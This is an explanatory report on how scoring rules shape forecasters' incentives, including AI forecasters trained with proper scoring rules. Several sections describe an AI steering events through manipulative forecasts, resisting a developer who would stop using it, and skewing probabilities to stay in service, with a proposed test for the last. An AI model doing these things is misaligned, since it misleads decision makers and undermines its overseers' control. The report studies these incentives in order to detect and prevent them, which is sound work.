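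Boeken and colleagues found a way to recover an honest forecast for the chosen action. The decision maker pays the forecaster the utility she obtains, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and adds a strictly proper score that is also scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and then multiplied by a small number Δ:

payment = utility + Δ × (score of the forecast for the chosen action).

Their theorem requires the expected utilities of any two actions to differ by more than Δ. If the forecaster steers the decision maker to a worse action, it loses more than Δ in utility, and even a perfect accuracy score can't make up for that. Once the forecaster has led her to the best action, it can gain more only by forecasting that action's outcome accurately.

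For the two products, the expected utilities are 0.5 and 0.25, so Δ can be 0.2. Adding 1 to the Brier score puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. If the forecaster is honest and the company launches A, it expects a total of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75, or 0.65. The forecaster would expect about 0.41 if it steered the company to B, and about 0.62 if it exaggerated A's chance to 90%.

This doesn't contradict Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem, which covers every belief the expert might hold, including beliefs under which two actions are equally good or nearly so. Boeken and colleagues exclude those cases, so the decision maker has to know, before she sees any forecasts, that her choice won't be close.

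Suppose one action has a 52% chance of a utility of 1 and a 48% chance of 0, while another yields 0.5 for certain. The first is better because its expected utility is 0.02 higher. But if the decision maker has set Δ at 0.2, the forecaster expects a score of about 0.67 from the first action and 0.70 from the second, because it can predict the second perfectly. It will therefore steer her to the slightly worse action.

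The loss in that case is small and never much larger than Δ. A decision maker who doesn't mind losing up to 0.2 in utility could ignore the condition. If she does mind, she can lower Δ to 0.01, but then the forecaster has little reason to be careful. It would lose only about 0.0001 points by reporting 62% instead of 52%. In practice, an incentive that small may not influence people or training processes.

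If success and failure are the only outcomes and success is worth 1, the decision maker doesn't need to know the gap. With the Brier score on the same scale, an honest forecaster's expected payment is q + Δ(1 − q + q²), where q is the chance of success. This rises with q for any Δ up to 1, so the forecaster prefers the better action, however close the choice. For decisions with more outcomes, Boeken and colleagues suggest that the decision maker could plausibly know the gap when choosing whether to take a single high-risk, high-reward action, such as a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign.

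Neither version gives the forecaster a reason to be accurate about rejected actions, except as needed to ensure that the decision maker rejects them. A company that later reconsidered product A would therefore have to ask for a new forecast.

### Judging advice that nobody followed

Rejecting actions also makes it hard to judge an adviser from experience. A government that ignores the opposition's proposals never finds out what they would have achieved, and a company that overrules an AI's recommendation never finds out what following it would have achieved.

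In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) asks whether an outside observer can tell which of two parties is better informed. In each round, a decision maker takes an action and an adviser recommends one. The observer sees both choices but only the result of the action taken. One of the two parties knows everything the other knows and has further information that would improve the decisions. The observer gives each round a numerical score and uses the average to decide which party that is.

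If both parties simply choose what they believe is best, we can't tell from the record whether following the adviser would have led to better results. But Babichenko proved that if both know about the test, care only about winning it, and choose at the same time, a suitable score identifies the better-informed party in the long run. No such score works in general if one party can see the other's choice first.

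Even the successful test may lead a decision maker who wants to pass it to take worse actions. With two actions to choose from, no score can both identify the better-informed party and guarantee more than half of the welfare that the best decisions would produce. The decision maker could achieve half by tossing a coin. Babichenko contrasts this with tests that compare two forecasters of the same events, which can usually identify the better one while encouraging both to be accurate.

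Babichenko acknowledges that the assumption that both parties care only about winning is extreme. A government or company that also cared about results would presumably do better than a coin toss. When the choice is between a risky project and a safe alternative, a score can identify the better-informed party if the adviser speaks first, but not if the decision maker does. An observer evaluating an AI adviser on such decisions should therefore record its recommendation before the decision maker commits.

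## What if the score is paid only in some outcomes?

A company that rejects an action never finds out how accurate the forecast for it was. In other cases, the event being forecast determines whether anyone scores the forecast. For example, nobody will pay forecasters after humanity goes extinct, and a betting site may cancel a question about a boxing match if one of the boxers withdraws.

The client who applied the Brier score only on rainy days was an extreme case. More generally, let r₁ be the probability that a forecaster receives a score if the event happens, and r₀ the probability that it receives one if the event doesn't happen. A forecaster that believes q and reports p has an expected Brier score of

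−q × r₁ × (1 − p)² − (1 − q) × r₀ × p².

The best report then satisfies

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × r₁/r₀.

Like the homeowner who feared a flood, the forecaster multiplies the odds it believes by a ratio, but it would do so even with no stake in the event and no aversion to risk.

### A correct answer to a different question

Suppose a start-up asks its accountant how likely it is to go bankrupt this year, and promises her a bonus based on her Brier score. The company will pay if it survives, but if it goes bankrupt, there is only a 10% chance that the administrators will honor the promise. If she believes the chance of bankruptcy is 30%, she maximizes her expected bonus by reporting about 4%.

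She would report the same number under any strictly proper rule. She can ignore the cases in which she receives no score, so she reports the probability of bankruptcy given that she receives one, which is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.70), or about 4%.

| Belief | Best report if r₁/r₀ = 0.01 | If r₁/r₀ = 0.1 | If r₁/r₀ = 1 | If r₁/r₀ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 4% | 30% | 81% |
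| 90% | 8% | 47% | 90% | 99% |

If she never receives a score after a bankruptcy, her best report is zero, whatever she believes. A larger bonus wouldn't help, because it raises the payment in both outcomes by the same proportion. Her track record wouldn't show that she had misreported her beliefs either. If she made such forecasts for many start-ups, about 4% of those counted in her record would go bankrupt, as she had forecast.

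Her number misleads only readers who take it for the overall probability of bankruptcy. When a site voids bets on a canceled boxing match, a 60% forecast means the favorite has a 60% chance of winning if the match takes place, which is probably what readers want to know.

Undetected failures have a slightly different effect, because the record usually shows a success instead of no outcome. If an engineer believes a bridge has a 30% chance of being cracked, but inspectors find only one crack in ten, his best report is 3%, the chance that they will record a crack.

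### Questions that resolve early

A forecaster can also be scored in every outcome but have the score count for more in some outcomes than in others. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found this problem at Good Judgment Open and several similar sites, which averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open.

In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks' time. If it doesn't happen then, the question stays open for a year and resolves as "no". A forecast made at the start determines the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it otherwise. The ratio r₁/r₀ is therefore 26, and the best initial report is 74%. The distortion can be larger for a rarer event. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a year-long question, and no chance afterward, the best report on that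 day is 79%.

A site could avoid this by dividing by the scheduled length of the question and counting the unused days as perfect forecasts. But the site can't make forecasters care equally about points they receive at different times. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster in the top 1% on the platform CSET-Foretell commenting on a question about antitrust lawsuits against technology companies. He wrote that a "yes" would soon earn him many points, but a "no" would probably take five years, and "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then".

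Datasets of past questions can have the same flaw. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so anyone who knows that the question had an answer by 2025 can infer that the answer is "no". In one dataset of questions that had resolved by January 2024, they found that at least 3.8% had resolved early in this way. In another dataset, at least 10% had.

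Paleka and colleagues mention the question of whether Sudan will experience a civil war before 2036. Such a question can enter a dataset before 2036 only if the answer is "yes", so r₀ is zero and the best report is 100%. A model trained on many questions of this kind could learn to overstate the chance of wars, even if nobody tells it how the developer chose the questions. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which the developer could already have checked every possible answer. This leaves fewer questions and excludes those about the distant future.

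### Judging forecasters by disasters

People often judge forecasts only after something has gone wrong. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes what happens when people judge forecasters only after disasters. In that case r₀ is zero, and a forecaster does best by always predicting disaster. A skillful forecaster must then choose between honesty and a good reputation.

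They demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable one. A "perfect" forecaster reported the predictable part. An "extremist" had the same information but always added 2.5, which was two and a half times the standard deviation of the outcomes. Over all the outcomes, the perfect forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was 1.61 and the perfect forecaster's was 2.12. The ranking reversed only because the outcomes were hard to predict; when the predictable part was large enough, the perfect forecaster did better even on the extreme cases.

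*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) recommends grouping cases by forecast, as in an ordinary calibration check, instead of by outcome. Grouping by outcome makes even a good forecaster look biased. For example, among the items a supermarket didn't sell on a given day, every forecast was too high, because sales forecasts are never negative.

Someone who cares mainly about floods may still want a score that emphasizes them. One approach is to convert a forecast of the water level into a forecast of how high the water will rise if there is a flood, and score it only when there is one. This is proper, but it ignores the probability that the forecaster gave to a flood, as *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) points out. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) proves that adding a strictly proper score for whether a flood occurs fixes this. The evaluator then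 has to score the years without a flood too. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, proper scores that emphasized high outcomes again ranked the perfect forecaster first.

### When adding a constant matters

Adding the same number to every score makes no difference to an ordinary forecaster. If some outcomes go unscored, the forecaster gets the extra points only in the scored ones. This still doesn't change the best report if the forecaster has no influence, but it changes which outcome a forecaster who can influence the result will try to bring about.

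Suppose a company asks for the chance that a new product will succeed if launched. If the forecast is below 40%, the company cancels the launch and the forecaster receives no score. Under the plain Brier score, which is never positive, a canceled launch is as good for the forecaster as a perfect forecast. A forecaster that believes the product has a 50% chance of success expects a score of −0.25 from an honest report, but it can get zero by reporting 39%.

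If the company adds one point to every score, the forecaster has an incentive to get the product launched. If it believes the product has a 30% chance of success, it can report 40% and expect a score of 0.78, whereas an honest report would score zero. No constant removes the incentive to influence the launch decision for every belief. Adding 0.25 would make the forecaster indifferent about launching a product with a 50% chance of success, but it would still expect to gain 0.16 points from launching one with a 90% chance.

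Human forecasters face a similar incentive when they can choose their questions. If a site ranks them by average score, skipping a question has the same effect as scoring their current average on it. Sempere and Lawsen proved that someone who averages −0.09 should skip every question with a probability between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly. A forecast between 30% and 70% would lower her average whatever happened. Metaculus, where forecasters compete for points, instead encouraged them to answer, because they generally lost points only when they were both confident and wrong. One of the two researchers, who was among the site's top 50 forecasters, thought that a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months just by copying the community's median forecast.

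For an AI that maximizes its total score, these effects could add up over many questions. If it expects −0.2 on each of 1,000 future questions, an event that ended all scoring would raise its expected total by 200 points. If the developer added one point to each score, the same event would lower the expected total by 800 points. The AI would then have a reason to prevent a catastrophe, but also to resist a developer who wanted to stop asking it questions.

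### Forecasting human extinction

Extinction is the clearest case in which r₁ is zero. The Metaculus question *human extinction by 2100* (jzima, 2017) asks whether humans will go extinct before that year, and the community forecast has recently been 1%. A half-joking commenter, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *some global catastrophic risk estimates*, recommended forecasting the lowest possible probability, because the forecaster gets the most points if humanity survives and nobody will be interested if it doesn't. The person who quoted the comment thought that at least some forecasters took such advice seriously.

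The Forecasting Research Institute tried to avoid this incentive in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments). According to the essay *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the prize money rewarded other things, such as persuasive arguments, accurate forecasts of smaller disasters, and good guesses about what other participants would say. For forecasts of extinction itself, the organizers relied largely on participants' honesty.

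*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, with AI experts putting the chance that it would cause extinction at 3% and superforecasters at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion and prizes for persuasion hardly changed either group's estimates.

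Some readers suspected that superforecasters gave low probabilities of extinction because they were used to contests in which nobody can win by predicting it. *The Extinction Tournament* replies that misreporting such small probabilities is hardly worthwhile. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believed 3% and reported 0.4% would gain less than 0.001 points if humanity survived. But a reward that small also gives forecasters little reason to work out whether the answer is 3% or 0.4%.

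The tournament's other questions give a better reason to doubt that missing payments explain the gap. The participants also forecast whether AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. Most people would survive such a disaster, so many forecasters could still collect a prize. The median AI expert nevertheless gave it a 12% chance and the median superforecaster about 2%. (A disaster on that scale might end the tournament too, so the comparison isn't conclusive.)

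### What each remedy requires

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests asking forecasters about early warning signs that can be checked within a few years. Each sign should correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but weakly with the other signs. It also suggests having forecasters predict each other's long-run forecasts, because organizers can score those predictions within days.

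Scoring the signs gives forecasters a reason to be honest only about the signs. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of a limited nuclear war by 2035, and a 5% chance that such a war would lead to extinction. The organizers can test the 20% but not the 5%. They also need to know how the signs relate to the outcome, which forecasters often disagree about.

Accuracy on short-run questions also did not show whose long-run forecasts to trust. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute examined the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. The experts did better on AI benchmarks, where they gave the results that occurred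 an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. But predicting the pace of AI progress well does not guarantee an accurate forecast of whether AI will kill everyone.

A market on the site Manifold, *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign to* our survival, takes another approach. In 2100, a panel of experts will estimate how likely humanity's survival had been, and the market will pay out on their estimate. A forecast above zero risk can therefore pay off, but only survivors will serve on the panel. Suppose the century is equally likely to be safe, with no risk of extinction, or dangerous, with a 50% risk. The overall risk is 25%. Survivors are twice as likely to have lived through a safe century as a dangerous one, so even if the panel could tell which it had been, its risk estimate would average only 17%.

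If r₁ and r₀ are both above zero, the designer can adapt the remedy for decision markets by dividing each score by the chance that the forecaster would receive it. In the start-up example, the administrators would multiply the accountant's score by ten whenever they paid her, and her best report would again be 30%. Adding a constant to the score would also no longer change the best report. But the designer must know the ratio r₁/r₀. If the administrators multiplied the score by ten but honored only 5% of such promises, the accountant would report 18%.

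Medical statisticians use a similar method when patients leave a study before anyone knows how long they will live, but it depends on assumptions about why they leave. According to *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022), two versions of the Brier score for survival data are proper only if leaving is unrelated to the time of death and to the patients' recorded characteristics. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) lets leaving depend on those characteristics, but assumes that among patients with the same characteristics, leaving is unrelated to the time of death. Neither condition holds when the event itself prevents scoring, so the designer would have to learn r₁ and r₀ from another source.

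When r₁ is zero, reweighting can't help, but the designer can pay in advance. For a report of p, she could pay 2p − p² points immediately and take back 2p points at the deadline if the event hasn't happened. The forecaster's expected total is q² − (p − q)², which is highest when it reports p = q. A forecaster that believed the risk of extinction was 3% would receive 0.0591 points now and repay 0.06 if humanity survived.

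To set the repayment, the designer needs to know how much the forecaster values later points relative to immediate ones. If it values points in the repayment 10% less than points in the advance, its best report rises from 3% to 13%. She could correct for this by increasing the repayment by the right amount, provided she can still collect it decades later.

Payment in advance also works only if the forecaster anticipates the repayment. In training, a developer adjusts an AI according to the rewards it has received. If she waits until the deadline, she can do so only if humanity has survived, in which case the advance and the repayment always add up to −p², so training would push the forecast toward zero. If she adjusts the AI as soon as it receives the advance, before any repayment, training would push the forecast toward 100%.

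## Do AI forecasters trained today have these incentives?

Unlike the forecasters in the earlier examples, a language model in training need not work out what each report would earn it and choose the best one. It makes forecasts, and an algorithm scores them and adjusts the model to make forecasts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This process teaches the model to influence events only if influencing them raises its score during training. In two training methods that researchers described in detail in 2026, the model couldn't influence the events because they were over before it made its forecasts.

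### Training on questions with known answers

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses 8,041 yes-or-no questions generated from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, such as whether André Ventura would win Portugal's presidential runoff in February 2026. For each question, the model receives only news from before a cutoff date, writes out its reasoning and gives a probability. A separate system determines the outcome from later news.

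The model answers each question eight times. The algorithm scores each forecast against the outcome, subtracts the average of the eight scores, and makes the forecasts that scored above average more likely. If the event happened, this favors the highest forecast, even if the evidence supported a lower one. Over thousands of questions these errors tend to cancel out, so the training favors honest probabilities.

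Turtel and colleagues trained five copies of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, each with a different strictly proper scoring rule as its reward, and tested them on 965 other questions. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies after sorting the forecasts into ten bins.

| Reward in training | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Calibration error, in points |
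|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | −0.186 | −0.559 | 11.0 |
| Logarithmic | −0.165 | −0.513 | 4.3 |
| Brier | −0.165 | −0.519 | 5.7 |
| Spherical | −0.168 | −0.527 | 5.4 |
| Beta rule weighted toward low probabilities | −0.168 | −0.522 | 4.5 |
| Beta rule weighted toward 50% | −0.173 | −0.554 | 9.5 |

In theory, all five rules reward the same reports, but the rule that concentrates its penalties near 50% left most of the calibration error in place. Only 27% of the events in the training questions happened, so honest forecasts would often have been well below 50%, where this rule hardly penalizes mistakes. This result is a reason to doubt the exponential rule described earlier, which limits steering but also penalizes errors very unevenly.

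The differences between the other rules are less certain, because Turtel and colleagues ran most versions only once. When they trained the logarithmic and Brier versions three times each, small differences in overall score depended on the random starting conditions. But the logarithmic version consistently gave less erratic forecasts, and the Brier version made better use of the evidence.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained a model to find its own evidence. It forecast 1,028 events from Polymarket at several dates before each one resolved, using a search tool that returned only articles available by that date. The reward was the Brier score plus a penalty for badly formatted answers. On later events, the model's average score improved from −0.731 to −0.626. (These scores are lower than those in the table because they add up the squared errors over all the possible outcomes.)

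They also showed that a training algorithm can distort forecasts even if the scoring rule is proper. A common algorithm, GRPO, divides the rewards for each group of answers by their standard deviation. For a yes-or-no question and a large group of answers, this pushes the model toward

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × σ₀/σ₁,

where q is the probability that the evidence supports, and σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the scores if the event happens and if it doesn't. (The formula leaves out a small constant that prevents division by zero.)

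The odds are multiplied by a ratio unrelated to the evidence, as with the accountant who might not receive her bonus. Suppose the evidence supports 70% and the model's answers are all close to 70%. Under the Brier score, their scores vary 7/3 times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. Because the algorithm divides by this variation, it pushes the model toward odds of 49 to 9, or 84%, and the target becomes more extreme as the model approaches it. Both research teams avoided the problem by leaving out the division. When Ye and colleagues put it back, the probabilities got worse, although the model picked the right outcome about as often.

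### How well AI forecasters do

AI forecasters have recently caught up with good human ones in live competitions. In early 2026, Metaculus compared a team of leading bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bot team scored 1.25 points worse on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points worse to 2.37 better. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots were 20 points behind. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in 2026.

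On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in the seasonal contest, which is open to humans and bots. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen cautions in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

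The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AIs are being compared with people who stopped forecasting for the benchmark two years ago. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that no forecaster on the benchmark, human or AI, had reliably beaten the market prices it was given.

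Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that the best AI forecasters are usually general models such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a "scaffold", a program that guides them through research and forecasting. Most of these models were not trained on a forecasting score. Their developers also trained them on many other tasks, so even if training on past questions is harmless, we can't infer from that what the leading forecasters have learned.

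### Why fixed outcomes don't reward steering

When the algorithm scores a forecast of an event that was over before the forecast was made, the forecaster cannot influence the outcome. If the company in the funding example had already succeeded or failed, a forecast of 100% would not affect the outcome, and the model would expect that forecast to score −0.40 instead of −0.24.

Even training on live questions wouldn't necessarily reward steering. Suppose a developer publishes one of the model's eight forecasts at random, waits for the outcome, and scores all eight against it. Seven are honest forecasts of 60% and one is an exaggerated 100%. If the influence is 0.5 and the developer publishes the 100% forecast, the company's chance of success rises to 80%. All eight forecasts then have an expected score of −0.20, because the more predictable outcome also improves the honest forecasts' expected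 scores. Since the algorithm rewards only differences within the group, the exaggerated forecast earns no extra reward. If the developer publishes an honest forecast instead, the exaggerated one has a worse expected score than the others.

This protection depends on comparing forecasts of the same event. If the developer published a single forecast for each company and compared scores across companies, the exaggeration would earn a higher average score. Neither Turtel and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues trained on forecasts that people had acted on. It is unclear whether any company trains on such forecasts. Torchcast, whose systems lead one of ForecastBench's rankings, uses some models it trained itself but keeps its methods private.

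Hudson describes four ways steering could arise even if no gradient update (the small adjustments that ordinary training makes to a model) directly rewards it. A model might search for the report with the best expected score. Developers or customers might select the models that steer. A model trained on past events might behave differently once it can influence events. And developers might create powerful models without using gradient updates.

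### Searching for the best report

A forecasting program could be built to steer outcomes by listing possible reports, predicting how readers would react to each, and publishing the one with the highest expected score. The publicly described bots in the Metaculus tournament don't appear to work this way. GreeneiBot2, the winner, runs several research processes and combines multiple forecasts. The best open-source bot takes the median of several models' forecasts, which doesn't favor reports that would make the event more predictable.

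A model could also learn to search this way without anyone intending it. It would then need to make conditional forecasts, such as what would happen if it reported 60% and what would happen if it reported 90%. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AIs were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought the AIs were still behind the best human forecasters. This weakness probably limits deliberate steering for now, though a crude guess about readers' reactions may be enough when the effect is obvious, as with a forecast of a bank run.

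Trading systems are closer to Hudson's description, because they choose actions based on expected profit. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, bets on Kalshi when its AI disagrees with the market. Its portfolio, which started at $100,000, gained 6% between June and September, according to the Hindustan Times. If a system's owner connected its betting to its published forecasts, the system could profit by publishing forecasts that moved prices. The article doesn't suggest that FutureSearch has done this.

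### Selecting models that steer

A developer who tries several models and keeps the best can reward steering without meaning to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this in very simple experiments. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data.

In one experiment, a model repeatedly predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But if the model predicted more than 0.5 for one, the other stopped varying on the next round and became easy to predict. The model could therefore reduce its later error by accepting a larger error now. Ordinary training, which adjusted the model to reduce its current error, almost never led it to do this.

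The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a model side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes the training settings. Models trained this way often learned to make the bad prediction. The measure of success was the same, but a copy that happened to make its own data easier to predict was more likely to survive. The effect was stronger in larger populations and with more frequent replacement.

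In a second experiment, each model played a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Cooperating lowered the immediate reward by half a point and raised the next round's reward by a full point. The training algorithm used only the immediate reward, so the model should have defected every time. With selection, however, models often cooperated.

One algorithm, Q-learning, failed this test even without selection. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It tended to repeat its last action, so most of its cooperation followed cooperation and earned zero, while most of its defection followed defection and lost half a point. Its reward estimates therefore didn't favor defection, although defecting would have earned more in any given round. So a developer can't assume that an algorithm ignores its long-term influence just because she set it to maximize immediate reward.

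Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choice of articles changed users' interests and which users stayed. Selection made its predictions more accurate sooner, but also made the audience change faster. Models trained with selection changed the audience more than models trained without it only once their accuracy exceeded 60%, which suggests that a model has to be fairly accurate before it can exploit its influence. Moving models between separate copies of the environment, so that they couldn't benefit from changes they had caused, largely solved the problem in the two simple tests but not in the recommender.

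Krueger and colleagues wanted to stop models from improving their scores by influencing the data they are scored on. Much of the later research on performative prediction has had a different aim. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field as looking for algorithms that produce models that do well on the data they bring about. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) extends the theory to "self-evolving" language models, whose updates change the data they will later learn from, and treats performative stability as a sensible target for them.

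Forecasting companies and researchers also select among models, but often by testing them on past events. Ye and colleagues chose the final version of their model by its performance on events that had closed in January and February 2026. Startups re-run their bots on snapshots of old data to see which changes would have improved their forecasts. A model can't influence past events, so these methods don't favor steering.

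Tests on past events have a different disadvantage, because information about the outcome can leak into them. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to doubt claims of superhuman forecasting based on questions that had already resolved. Live tournaments avoid leakage, but they let a forecast affect its own score. They also influence how people build bots. Metaculus ranked 173 bots by their live results in early 2026, and its *What AI forecasting strategy works best* compares their designs with their performance to help developers learn what works.

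Live results could select for steering more easily when the forecaster has more influence. Suppose a developer tests an honest model and a steering one on separate sets of questions like the funding example. With an influence of 0.5, the steering model scores 0.04 better per question on average, and the random variation in its average score falls to the size of that gain after about 100 questions. The number of questions needed rises to about 40,000 with an influence of 0.2 and more than nine billion with an influence of 0.01.

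On most tournament questions, a bot's forecast probably has almost no influence on the outcome. For example, a forecast of how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026 is unlikely to have changed the number. Rival bots also forecast the same events, so if one bot's forecast makes an event more predictable, the others benefit too.

Financial questions are more worrying. Toby Shevlane of the forecasting company Mantic says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the company's AI is "probably already having a small impact" on markets, because customers use it when making trading decisions. ForecastBench includes questions based on share prices, so a forecaster could affect some of the outcomes it is scored on if enough customers traded on its forecasts. Customers who chose a forecaster by their trading profits might also unintentionally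 favor one that moves prices.

### Improving a forecaster without gradient updates

Hudson doesn't say which other training methods might produce powerful models, but the clearest current example is improving a bot's scaffold. A developer can rewrite the bot's instructions, add a data source or change how it combines forecasts, all without adjusting the underlying model. A program could make these changes automatically and keep the ones that improved the score.

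An instruction such as "be bold when investors are watching" would lower a bot's score on past questions but might raise it on live questions that its forecasts could influence. The developer could at least read the instruction and notice what it does. It is much harder to notice a tendency stored in a model's weights.

### From past questions to live ones

Training on past events doesn't reward steering, but it may not prevent a model from steering later. A model might learn to report what the evidence supports, or it might learn to report whatever will score best, taking its own influence into account. These two kinds of model give identical forecasts on past questions, since neither can influence the outcome. They would differ only after someone published their forecasts, so the developer can't tell from the training scores which kind it has produced.

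The first tendency seems simpler to learn, because it doesn't require a theory of how readers react. The training questions may also discourage the second. Turtel and colleagues hide everything after the cutoff date, and Ye and colleagues use events that took place after the release of the model they trained. Given the information available to the model, many of these questions could still be open. A model that exaggerated whenever it seemed that readers might act on its forecast would sometimes exaggerate about events that were already over, and lose points.

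This would work only for situations that resemble the training questions. A model might notice that a search tool returns no results from after a certain date and conclude that its forecast can't affect anything. It might also have seen few questions whose outcome depends on the forecast, such as whether investors who read the forecast will fund a company.

Hudson's experiments in a toy environment give some indirect evidence. Models that had learned to steer decisions through their forecasts did so less after training that ignored the effect of forecasts on decisions. But those models were small networks trained only to predict. A general language model also has habits, and possibly goals, from its other training, and these could give it a stake in some of the events it forecasts.

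### Do the probabilities move when something depends on them?

Researchers could test for such a stake by asking a model for a probability and varying only the consequences of its answer. They could use the earlier example, in which a model stays in service if it puts its successor's chance of failing a safety test above 30%. A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measured whether a model's stated probabilities change with the consequences of stating them, including its own deployment or modification. Such studies may exist, but this report has no evidence on which to base an estimate.

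A test for these incentives would have to control for random variation in a model's answers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) examined how models revise probabilities when they receive new evidence, with nothing at stake. Their probabilities were 35 to 57 points higher after strengthening evidence than after weakening evidence. But when the locally run models received an identical prompt again, two answers differed by 8 to 10 points on average. A single pair of answers could therefore differ by several points even if the model didn't care about the consequences.

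Wording can also change how a model behaves. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted phrases expressing confidence or doubt into models' reasoning and recorded whether they then answered a problem themselves or delegated it to a tool. In the median experiment with open-weight models, delegation was 20.6 percentage points more common after doubt than after confidence. These changes were not concentrated on the problems where they would have helped. Similarly, a prompt that mentions replacing the model might change its answer by making it sound more cautious, even if the model has no preference about being replaced.

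Researchers could separate the effect of a stake from the effect of wording by reversing the rule in half the prompts. One half would say that the current model will be kept if its answer is above 30%, and the other half that it will be kept if its answer is below 30%, with the same threat mentioned in both. A model that favored answers that kept it in service would give higher probabilities in the first case than in the second, whereas a model that only became more cautious should shift in roughly the same direction in both.

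The experiment would be cheap. If repeated answers vary as much as those in *Hearsay or Fact?*, with a standard deviation of about 8 points, researchers would need about 40 answers to each version of a question to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, and about 250 for a two-point difference. They would also need many different questions, since a model might skew its answers about its successor but not about a rival company's product.

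## Can a different scoring scheme remove the incentive to steer?

The incentive to steer comes from one term in the expected Brier score, −q(1 − q), which is higher for more predictable events. A scheme that canceled this term would leave only the penalty for the forecaster's own error, (p − q)².

Researchers have proposed two ways to cancel the incentive to steer. Hudson subtracts rival forecasters' scores from the forecaster's own, because making an event easier to predict raises the rivals' scores just as much. Boeken and colleagues observe several outcomes, estimate how unpredictable they were, and penalize the forecaster only for the error that this unpredictability doesn't explain.

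### Paying forecasters to beat each other

In Hudson's scheme, a decision maker asks two or more forecasters for conditional forecasts, one for each action she might take. She chooses an action, observes the outcome, and pays each forecaster

its own score − the average score of its rivals.

The scores come from an ordinary strictly proper rule, applied to the forecasts for the chosen action. The payments always add up to zero.

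In the earlier example, a lone forecaster gained about 0.06 points by persuading the company to launch product B, which had a 25% chance of success, instead of product A, which had a 50% chance. With a second forecaster, each receives its own score minus the other's. If both are honest, each expects −0.25 minus −0.25, or zero, if the company launches A, and −0.19 minus −0.19, also zero, if it launches B. B is still easier to predict, but that no longer benefits either forecaster. For the same reason, neither would gain by making an outcome harder to predict.

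The forecasters may disagree, so the company needs a rule for combining their forecasts. In Hudson's main result, it uses the more favorable forecast for each product and launches the product that then looks best. Hudson calls this rule "optimistic" in an earlier version of the paper. The table shows the expected payments when both forecasters are honest about B:

| First forecaster's report for A | Second forecaster's report for A | Product launched | First forecaster's payment | Second forecaster's payment |
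|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | A | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | A | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 20% | B | 0 | 0 |

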